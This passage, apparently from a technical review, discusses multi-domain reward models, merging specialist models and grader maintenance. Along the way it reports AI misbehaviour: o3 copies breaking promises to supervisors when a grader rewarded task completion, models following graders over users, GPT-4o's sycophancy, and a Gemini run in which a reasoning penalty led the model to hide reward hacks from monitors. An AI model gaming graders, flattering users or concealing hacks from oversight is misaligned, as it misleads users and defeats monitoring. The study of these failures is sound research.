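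Users send requests after training is over, so there may be no grader left to exploit. But the way they frame a request can make it resemble one training domain more than another. If the graders for those domains had different standards, the framing may bring out the more lenient standard. Some people will do this deliberately, and others will do it without noticing, such as someone who asks about a biopsy in a companion app.

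A developer can check whether a policy is exploiting the router by comparing how often the router chooses each grader for the same prompts at the start and end of training. To check whether framing matters to users, the developer can instead use matched prompts that differ only in setting.

The evidence for these exploits is uneven.

| Exploit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Answers that stay just above a safety threshold | Predicted from the rule; Touvron and colleagues did not report it |
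| Very safe answers that make up for unsafe ones | Peng and colleagues observed it in small models but did not compare domains |
| A habit that one grader rewards and the others don't score | Han and colleagues observed it in a live test |
| Answers written to attract a lenient grader | Predicted from the way some routers work |
| Requests framed to resemble another domain | Settings changed models' choices in the Multitudes experiment, which did not trace the effect to graders |

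### Policies that work out what the grader wants

A policy can exploit all of these rules without any concept of a grader, since training strengthens whatever happened to earn a reward. A more capable policy may reason about what its grader will reward and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, since either can occur without the other. A model that finds an unintended way to score points is hacking even if it never thinks about reward. If a model could rig its own tests but holds back because a grader would probably notice, it is reward-seeking without hacking.

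Reward-seeking could be a particular problem with domain-specific graders. A policy that can predict which grader will score its answer could score well by being candid for the medical grader and comforting for the companion grader, without any settled priority between candour and comfort. It would do well on each domain's tests, but its answer to the biopsy message would depend on which grader it predicted.

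*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this tendency. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In the documents for one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the documents for the other, these preferences were swapped.

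They put this information in training documents because a model might not believe it in a prompt, or might recognise the prompt as a test. In one trial with a stated preference, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

In the main honesty experiment, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

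| Stage of o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually dishonest when it had learned the opposite. A developer who tested it under only one of these conditions would have seen either a very honest model or a very dishonest one.

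The researchers also used 14 coding evaluations where the conflict was over neutral style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, so training seems to have made it more sensitive to graders in particular. In a separate test of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

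Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might rely on what generally pleases users in ordinary chat, but in coding tasks that resemble its training, it might reason explicitly about graders. An assistant could therefore apply its values for different reasons in different domains, even if its answers looked consistent.

### Varied training and a single overused model

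Developers normally deal with a bad shortcut by adding examples where it fails. Højmark and colleagues doubt this will work for reward-seeking. A policy that correctly predicts what each new grader scores highly will earn a high reward on the new examples too, so training on them would not discourage it.

Task variety might even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training is limited to 1,000 updates. If they all come from one task, every update can reinforce a habit that works only on that task. If they are spread across 100 tasks, only about 10 updates can reinforce a habit specific to one task, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works on every task, such as working out what the grader rewards.

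Two recent theoretical works reach this conclusion more formally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* finds a similar effect in a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can take over even if it is unlikely at the start, as long as training is varied enough, and the less likely it is, the more variety is needed.

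The experimental evidence is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after training with verifiers, and did not find the effect. This was a smaller project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that training with verifiers doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favour, and has no special status among them.

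The o3 experiment also followed a single training run over time. It didn't compare narrow training with varied training, or one grader with several. The variety of tasks and the number of graders are separate choices, since a developer can use one preference model for a hundred kinds of task. A policy could learn to score well with that model on all of them, perhaps just by picking up fixed habits such as a polished style. If the graders differ, fixed habits will earn less reward and recognising the grader will earn more. Domain-specific graders could therefore plausibly lead to more reward-seeking, but this is still a prediction.

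Anthropic's early assistant and DeepSeek-R1 provide much more direct evidence of the opposite risk, training too hard against one reward model. Using several graders limits the damage from a flaw in one of them, but Meta's experience with hearts shows that some damage can still occur.

The form of the score may matter as well as the number of graders. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried scoring each investigation on its own. When the auditor was rewarded for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When the reward instead depended on identifying a behaviour planted in the target, it learned to describe conclusions it hadn't established.

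Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and this method proved harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep false alarms low. In a multi-domain pipeline, the equivalent would be to include prompts where the behaviour a grader usually rewards is wrong, such as chats that the user doesn't want to end.

On this evidence, the risk of reward-seeking is a reason to hide from the policy which grader will score an answer, but not a strong enough reason to go back to a single preference model. In one hand-picked transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late copy of o3 followed the grader instead of the user. In another, a model added irrelevant code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it.

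Hiding such clues will work only up to a point, because a policy can often infer the domain from the prompt. Giving the graders the same priorities is a more lasting protection. If the medical and companion graders reward the same trade-off between candour and comfort, a policy gains nothing by changing that trade-off to suit the grader it expects.

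## What is lost when specialist models are merged

Even when every grader has the same priorities, the finished assistant may not. Developers who train separate specialists still have to combine them, because running a dozen models for every user is expensive and one conversation can cover several domains. Merging loses some of what the specialists learned. It can also shift the balance between values, even though no grader rewarded that shift.

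### One student, many teachers

DeepSeek-V4 and several other recent models merge their specialists by on-policy distillation, the method that trained the distilled judge in *RM-OPD*. Here the student is the future assistant and the specialists are its teachers. With N teachers, DeepSeek minimises a weighted sum:

w₁ D(student ‖ teacher₁) + w₂ D(student ‖ teacher₂) + … + w_N D(student ‖ teacher_N)

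Each weight w usually reflects the importance of that specialist. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each point in the answer, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over every possible next token, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that have very low probability under the teacher.

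Read literally, the formula has every teacher grading every answer. In practice, the prompt's domain selects the teacher.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why the student model learns from its own answers. If the student makes a mistake halfway through a solution, an answer written by the teacher doesn't show how to continue from there. A teacher that reads the student's attempt can give feedback at that point, although even a capable teacher's feedback can be misleading when the attempt starts badly.

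Suppose a medical specialist would open its reply to the biopsy message with the diagnosis 90% of the time and with sympathy 10% of the time, while for a companion specialist the figures are 20% and 80%. Training pushes the student's probability of opening with the diagnosis towards 90% if the message is labelled "medical" and towards 20% if it is labelled "companion". If each teacher supervises half the attempts, the student's summed divergence from the two teachers is smallest at 60%, because each option's best probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities (√(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 for the diagnosis and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28 for sympathy). Even perfect distillation would therefore either preserve the specialists' disagreement or replace it with a compromise that depends on how attempts are routed to the teachers.

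A developer can avoid merging by training one policy on all the prompts and rewards together. Another option is to combine the specialists' parameters directly, with no further training. If all the specialists started from the same model, the merged parameters are

start + λ × (sum of each specialist's changes from the start)

A plain average of three specialists sets λ to one third, which scales each specialist's changes to a third of their full strength. Task arithmetic lets the developer choose a larger λ.

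### How much of the gain survives

DeepSeek says that distillation largely avoids the losses common with joint training and weight merging. In a smaller public comparison, *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), plain distillation did worse than both joint training and the better of two weight merges. The researchers trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from one model with 3 billion parameters. They gave every prompt its correct domain label, so routing mistakes couldn't explain any loss. The table's last column shows how much of the specialists' average improvement over the starting model each method kept.

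| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 0% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 100% |
| Plain average of weights | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 32.9% |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 35.6% |
| Joint training on all rewards | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 49.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 71.7% |
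| Corrected distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 83.4% |

Three separate students, each distilled from one teacher, together kept 88% of the gain. Distillation itself therefore loses little, and most of the loss comes from training one set of parameters on all three teachers.

Disagreement between the teachers over individual tokens probably wasn't the main problem. Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score every token the student wrote, and the highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than about 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving the most disputed tokens out of training lowered the overall score by 0.5 to 0.75 points.

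This result is less reassuring about values, because teachers of these three skills seldom conflict over them. A choice between values may also depend on very few tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal. A developer could run the same measurement on a medical specialist and a companion specialist, checking both how many tokens they disagree on and where those tokens fall.

The larger problem was that the teachers had unequal influence on the student. Instruction-following answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Training averaged the error over all tokens, so instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens. Instruction following also lost the most in the merge, finishing about six points below a student taught by that specialist alone.

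The researchers made three corrections. They reweighted the tokens so that each domain counted equally, multiplying the weight of each instruction-following token by about 33. They then shifted weight towards whichever domain the student was furthest from mastering. Finally, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, because the student changes between updates that reuse the same batch of answers.

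These corrections account for only part of the rise from 35.6% to 83.4% in the share of the gain kept, because the final run also used a different batch setting. With that setting, plain distillation scored 29.28 overall instead of 28.05, keeping about 54% of the gain. The corrections added about 2 of the 3.2 points of improvement.

### The opposite imbalance

A month later, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, reached a seemingly opposite diagnosis. They merged specialists in the same three domains at three sizes of Qwen3.5 and found that instruction following dominated the student's training. It again supplied about 1% of the tokens, but at the start of training it produced 94% of the combined gradient in the 4-billion-parameter student. Little of the mathematics specialist's gain reached the student.

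For each domain, they measured the spread of the teacher's feedback, meaning the standard deviation of log q − log p over the tokens the student wrote. They then multiplied that domain's feedback by

spread over all domains ÷ spread in this domain

and kept the result between 0.25 and 4. Instruction following usually sat at the lower limit, so its feedback counted for a quarter of its original strength. The table shows average scores on six tests.

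| Model | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Best student with a single teacher | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Plain distillation, three teachers | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Distillation with rescaled feedback | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Imitation of answers the teachers wrote | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

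Turning down instruction following alone produced most of the improvement at the two smaller model sizes. Even the improved method trailed task arithmetic, and imitating the teachers' written answers did best at every size. The methods used different amounts of text and computation, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives little support for expecting on-policy distillation to do best.

Both diagnoses can be right, because a teacher's influence depends on how many tokens its domain supplies, how training averages those tokens, how strong the feedback on each one is, and whether the resulting updates point the same way. Gao and colleagues averaged over tokens, so long answers counted for more, while Li and colleagues averaged within each answer first, so short and long answers counted equally.

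The averaging rule explains only part of the difference. When Li and colleagues recalculated the gradient with an average over tokens, instruction following still supplied 88% of it. Its feedback varied several times more than the feedback for mathematics, but this alone can't offset having 1% of the tokens. The many small updates from a long solution may largely cancel out, while those from instruction following reinforce one another. Gao and colleagues estimated influence from the number of tokens and the size of the feedback, which wouldn't reveal such an effect.

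The experiments probably also differed in substance, since more weight on instruction following helped in one and less weight helped in the other. The specialists came from different models and training runs, and Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from their own method in an earlier comparison on Qwen3. A developer therefore can't use the share of safety prompts, or even of safety tokens, to predict how strongly a safety teacher will shape the assistant, and has to measure the teacher's effect on the model being trained.

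### When mathematics and chat pull apart

Open conversation is closer than instruction following to the hard cases for values, and it seems to be more fragile. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined mathematics, scored by correctness, with chat, scored by a reward model. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

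| Method | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat first, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics first, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Joint training | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Plain average of two specialists' weights | 59.6 | 6.9 |
| Joint training with conflicts removed | 60.0 | 50.6 |

Averaging the weights kept nearly all the mathematical skill but lost most of the chat quality, which scored about 48 in a model trained on chat alone. A developer who tested the merged model only on problems with checkable answers would have missed the loss in chat quality. The merges in the two distillation studies worked better, perhaps partly because their specialists began from models that had already learned all the skills involved.

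Joint training also fell well short in chat. The researchers found that the gradients for mathematics and chat often conflicted, and that the amount of conflict varied between parts of the network. Their remedy checks each part separately. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ point partly against each other, it removes the conflicting portion of each:

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂, and the same for g₂ with the roles reversed

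For example, let g₁ be (1, 0) and g₂ be (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the first task. After the correction they become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both tasks.

Conflicts like these can occur even though disputed tokens were rare in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because that experiment measured whether teachers preferred the same words, while Cai and colleagues measured whether two rewards moved the parameters in opposing directions. The remedy removes the conflict for a single step, but it doesn't determine how much weight candour should get.

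### Tasks that need two specialists

A merged model can match its teachers in each subject and still do badly on tasks that combine subjects. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After distillation in mathematics, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training material. On harder mathematics outside that range, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from.

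The researchers then taught pairs of skills separately and tested them together. Training on code and on long documents improved the student on all three tests of those individual skills. On questions about large bodies of code, which need both skills, the student scored 44, the same as before training, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58. Combining code with tool use worked somewhat better, raising the student's score on real software repairs from 6.63 to 8.05, but the teacher scored 9.84. Across three such pairings, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

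Joint training on all the rewards had a similar gap, so avoiding distillation doesn't by itself solve the problem. In a small artificial arithmetic test, joint training eventually overtook distillation on combinations that neither had been trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that a verifier can keep rewarding correct answers where an imperfect teacher provides no independent check.

Broader training data helped in the mathematics experiments. Student models trained only on school mathematics got worse at hard problems, even with a larger teacher. Replacing a tenth of that material with more varied problems raised the student's scores above its starting model's on all five tests. Adding coding prompts, with the original model as the teacher for those prompts, also recovered some lost ability. Developers of large assistants use far more varied data than these experiments did, so their models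 may lose less ability.

All these tests concern skills. But the biopsy message in a companion app calls for both accuracy and kindness, which training may have taught separately. An assistant that is accurate in medical tests and kind in companion tests may not manage both at once.

### Beam's two teachers

Reflection's merge is the best published evidence of how merging affects conduct. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two copies of the model that served as teachers. The alignment teacher was trained on the five principles, and the agentic teacher was trained for coding, reasoning and tool use. The student first imitated examples from both. It then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the system picked a teacher at random for each answer, with odds that depended on the kind of prompt.

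| Kind of prompt | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding, terminal work, search | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, supplied or long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, knowing when to decline, identity, safety | 0% | 100% |

The merged model kept most of what its teachers could do. On one coding test it scored 40.2 against the agentic teacher's 43.4, but on another it beat that teacher by 67.1 to 62.2. On a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, it scored 11.3 against the alignment teacher's 10.7.

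Beam's safety behaviour changed more. In relative terms, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% during the merge, and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If the changes are measured from the alignment teacher, the teacher's rates were about 93% and 74%.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on how much harm a developer will accept in exchange for fewer needless refusals. But it shows that merging can shift the balance between safety and helpfulness, even though *Beam Model Technical Report* says the merge used no reward beyond the teachers' probabilities. Reflection saw the same pattern in repeated training rounds, where reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher more cautious and the merge undid part of that. A developer who tunes this balance in a specialist therefore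 has to check it again in the merged assistant.

### Where the alignment teacher is absent

Only the agentic teacher supervises ordinary coding, terminal and search prompts. If a programmer asks whether a library is safe for patient records and the prompt is labeled as coding, the student learns from the agentic teacher how readily to guess, even though Reflection trained the alignment teacher specifically to know when to decline. An alignment teacher that supervises mostly conversation may therefore have little influence on how the assistant behaves when it uses tools. This is an inference from how the prompts are routed, and none of these studies tests it directly.

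Good conduct can spread between domains, which might fill the gap. But it lasts most easily where nothing discourages it, and on coding prompts the merge trains the student to behave like the agentic teacher. If that teacher guesses, the student will tend to guess on those prompts too.

Reflection covered the most dangerous cases. The alignment teacher's safety training included tasks where a model with tools might take an unsafe action or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Safety prompts go only to that teacher. The company also tests whether models withhold unsafe actions when a simulated user keeps pressing for them. Neither measure targets subtler trade-offs, such as whether to admit that a repair only hides a bug.

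The closest published test examined the reverse problem, whether conversational prompts weaken a merged model's reasoning. Reflection's team worried about "split-braining", in which a merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on cues in the prompt. The team placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant drop. While building the test, however, they found that models sometimes ignored small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before behaving as the alignment teacher would. The team took this as a sign that some agentic habits were deeply ingrained.

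The missing experiment would give the merged model and both teachers the same choice about honesty or caution, once in a chat and once in a coding session, and compare their answers. If the merged model's answers matched the alignment teacher's in chat and the agentic teacher's in code, the developer could also send some coding prompts to the alignment teacher, though this would probably make the merged model somewhat worse at coding.

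## The cost of maintaining one reward model or many

A developer who has merged a set of specialist models and tested the result has to repeat much of that work for the assistant's next version. Reward models become less accurate as the assistant changes, so the developer has to keep collecting human judgments, correcting the reward models and checking the effects of those corrections. The number of reward models affects how much work this takes and what can go wrong.

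### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why training the reward model on more of the earlier answers doesn't make it accurate on the new ones. A reward model that can't represent human judgment exactly learns the best approximation for the answers in its training data, and the best approximation for the new answers would be different.

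Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length. It is 5 at 100 words, 8 at 200, 9 at 300, 8 at 400 and 5 at 500. The early policy writes between 100 and 300 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to those answers. The line rises 2 points for every extra 100 words, and a million more short answers would give the same line. The policy therefore learns to write longer answers. At 500 words, the reward model's score is about 13, while the true quality has fallen to 5. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but their scores for kinds of answers missing from their training data are still guesses.

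In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens in the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta retrained its preference model whenever a new batch of comparisons arrived, and tested each version on every batch. The table shows how often each version picked the answer that annotators preferred when they read existing conversations.

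| Preference model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost about 15 points in less than four weeks. When annotators chatted with the characters live, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. The changing policy may not explain the whole drop, because each batch came from new conversations and the product was also changing.

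Retraining restored the accuracy with little loss of performance on older batches. Nie and colleagues credit keeping the annotation guidelines almost unchanged, so that new labels didn't contradict old ones. This is encouraging for anyone maintaining a single preference model, although all the data came from social chat.

### Beam's record

Every two weeks, Reflection collected new labels for Beam on answers that the latest versions of the model and comparable outside models gave to 200 to 300 prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls human judgments the main defence against a policy that raises its reward in ways people don't like. Five annotators compared each pair of answers and rated them on the nine attributes of helpfulness. The final label was the mean of the labels from the three annotators who agreed most.

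Dropping outlying judgments reduces noise, but it can also hide a real disagreement. If three annotators want an answer about a biopsy to be blunt and two want it softened, the label may record only the majority's view.

The annotators may have shifted from coverage to focus because Beam's answers improved, rather than because they changed their minds about what makes a good answer. Early answers probably left out parts of the request, so completeness decided many comparisons. Once most answers were complete, they differed more often in padding and tangents. Either way, a grader calibrated on the early comparisons would have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to care more about focus.

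Reflection used the labels to calibrate both the generative reward model that supplied the helpfulness reward and a separate judge that compared candidate versions of Beam. The company updated the separate judge by trying variants of its instructions and looking for those that made its verdicts agree best with people's, which takes much less compute than retraining a network. This judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

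Helpfulness training took three attempts. In the first, Beam's scores on Reflection's conversation tests peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Reflection switched to stronger judges and reference answers for the second, but progress soon stalled. After the company fixed further reward hacks, scores rose throughout the third run and finished above those of all earlier runs.

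Reference answers can also go stale. Beam's reward depended on whether its answer beat a fixed reference answer. By the end of training, answers from mid-sized models were too easy to beat, and a policy that wins nearly every comparison has little to learn from them. The facts in a reference answer can go out of date too. Reflection dropped 2.6% of its prompts because none of the models it tried had produced an answer that was both accurate and current.

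Meta had a similar failure after release. The twelfth version of its chat model won 70.7% of reward-model comparisons on real users' prompts but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. When Meta deployed it, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model. This check needs no new labels, so a developer with ten reward models could realistically run it on all of them.

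Letting a grader label its own new training data saves money but may not keep the grader accurate. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested this with models that both create and judge images. During training, the correlation between a fixed judge and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. In a second experiment, the researchers updated the judge after each round on labels it had produced itself. The correlation recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth. Text judges may stay more reliable, but the result is a warning to developers who use the policy as its own judge, as DeepSeek does.

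### Counting the labels

Suppose a developer updates one preference model on a schedule like Reflection's, with 250 prompts per round, one pair of answers per prompt, five annotators per pair and 26 rounds a year.

250 × 5 × 26 = 32,500 judgments a year

Ten domain-specific preference models on the same schedule would need 325,000 judgments, compared with 32,500 for a single model. If each judgment takes five minutes, that is about 27,000 hours instead of 2,700, or roughly fifteen full-time annotators instead of one and a half. Judgments in medicine or law would also cost more per hour.

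These figures assume that every domain needs human labels, that each needs as many as the single model does, and that no label helps more than one grader. Each of these assumptions is probably false. If verifiers can score six of the ten domains, only four need preference labels, and the total falls to 130,000. A shared judge with a different rubric for each domain would reduce it further, because a correction to the judge can improve its verdicts in every domain.

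Verifiers and rubrics need upkeep too, but machines can do much of it. For Beam's tool-use tasks, Reflection replayed known solutions, where it had them, to check that they earned a reward of 1, and also checked that doing nothing earned 0. Rubrics for professional work took more effort. One judge checked whether a document met the written criteria, and another checked whether it achieved its purpose. If they disagreed, the task might be easy to exploit. During training, a further judge looked for shortcuts and gave zero to any attempt that used one. Reflection removed tasks with credible loopholes until someone had repaired and retested them.

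A single model also saves less than it appears to. If its 250 prompts cover ten domains equally, each domain gets only 25 per round. The measured accuracy of a grader that is right 80% of the time would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in each domain, compared with 5 points if all 250 prompts came from that domain. Combining five rounds would narrow the margin to about 7 points, but that takes ten weeks, and Meta's preference model became outdated in less than four. Measuring a single preference model's accuracy in every domain as precisely as that of ten separate models would therefore take nearly as many labels.

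Checking the boundaries between domains adds work. Ten domains form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and Upstage's twelve specialists would form 66. Checking each of the 45 boundaries with 50 prompts and five annotators would take 11,250 judgments, about a third of the single model's annual total. Far fewer could be enough for many pairs, such as mathematics and companion chat, because few requests belong to both. The boundary between medicine and companion chat clearly needs a thorough check.

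### A new signal that weakened an old one

Upkeep can also go wrong when every change looks like an improvement. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By that Sunday, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

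OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the primary signal. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings get half the weight of the primary signal, the flattering answer wins by 0.05. A developer who retested the primary grader would find nothing wrong with it.

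OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update. It has since said it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release. In this early assessment of its own mistake, OpenAI doesn't say how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

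Meta used the same kind of signal more cautiously. Nie and colleagues found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so they used predicted thumbs-up only to help select examples for the model to imitate. They relied on trained annotators for the main reward.

OpenAI also says that many users had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its testing. Graders and tests can therefore become inadequate even if the model and the annotators stay the same. A developer with separate graders might have to create one for personal advice, or at least notice that an existing domain now contains much more of it.

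### A penalty on the wrong text

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers monitor that working for signs of reward hacking. In October 2026, Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally scored this written reasoning with a grader that penalized shortcuts (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

The model kept taking shortcuts but discussed them less openly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

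In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop discussing hacking in the other run. Google took these figures from a small existing run that wasn't part of any production model to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning.

The mistake could happen with a single reward model, but every additional grader adds another connection to check. It also damaged a tool developers use to find other faults. Someone who watched only for talk of shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

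*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating rubrics, thresholds and the rules for combining scores as part of the reward function, and recording a new version when any of them changes. The record should also show which text each grader reads and how much its score counts. Such a record wouldn't have shown in advance that OpenAI's update was sycophantic or that Google's penalty was misdirected, but it would have made the cause of each problem easier to find.

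### Local repairs and wider tests

The table compares the work a faulty reward in one domain would create for a single preference model and for ten domain-specific graders, each with its own specialist.

| Task | One preference model | Ten domain-specific graders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grader | Retrain with data from every domain | Retrain with data from one domain |
| Recheck the grader | Ten domains and 45 boundaries | One domain and its nine boundaries |
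| Retrain the policy | Everything the model scored | One specialist, then the merge |
| Retest the assistant | Every domain | Every domain |

Separate graders save work on the first three tasks but not on the last. A fault in one domain may also need a correction in another, as it did when Reflection dealt with Beam's needless questions. And correcting a grader doesn't correct models that have already learned from it, which is why OpenAI's creature words persisted after the reward that had encouraged them was gone.

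Repairing graders separately can also make an assistant's values less consistent. If a developer recalibrates the medical grader in March and the companion grader in September, and annotators' priorities shift in between, as they did for Beam, the two graders will make different trade-offs even though the same people labelled the data under the same guidelines. Ten graders recalibrated at different times could diverge this way without anyone making a mistake. A single preference model avoids this because each update applies to every domain at once.

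Developers with several graders can check for drift by keeping a common set of answer pairs and having every preference-based grader judge them whenever any grader changes. With 250 pairs and ten graders, each check takes 2,500 automatic verdicts and no new human labels. Differing verdicts would show where the graders have drifted apart, but people would still have to decide which grader is right.
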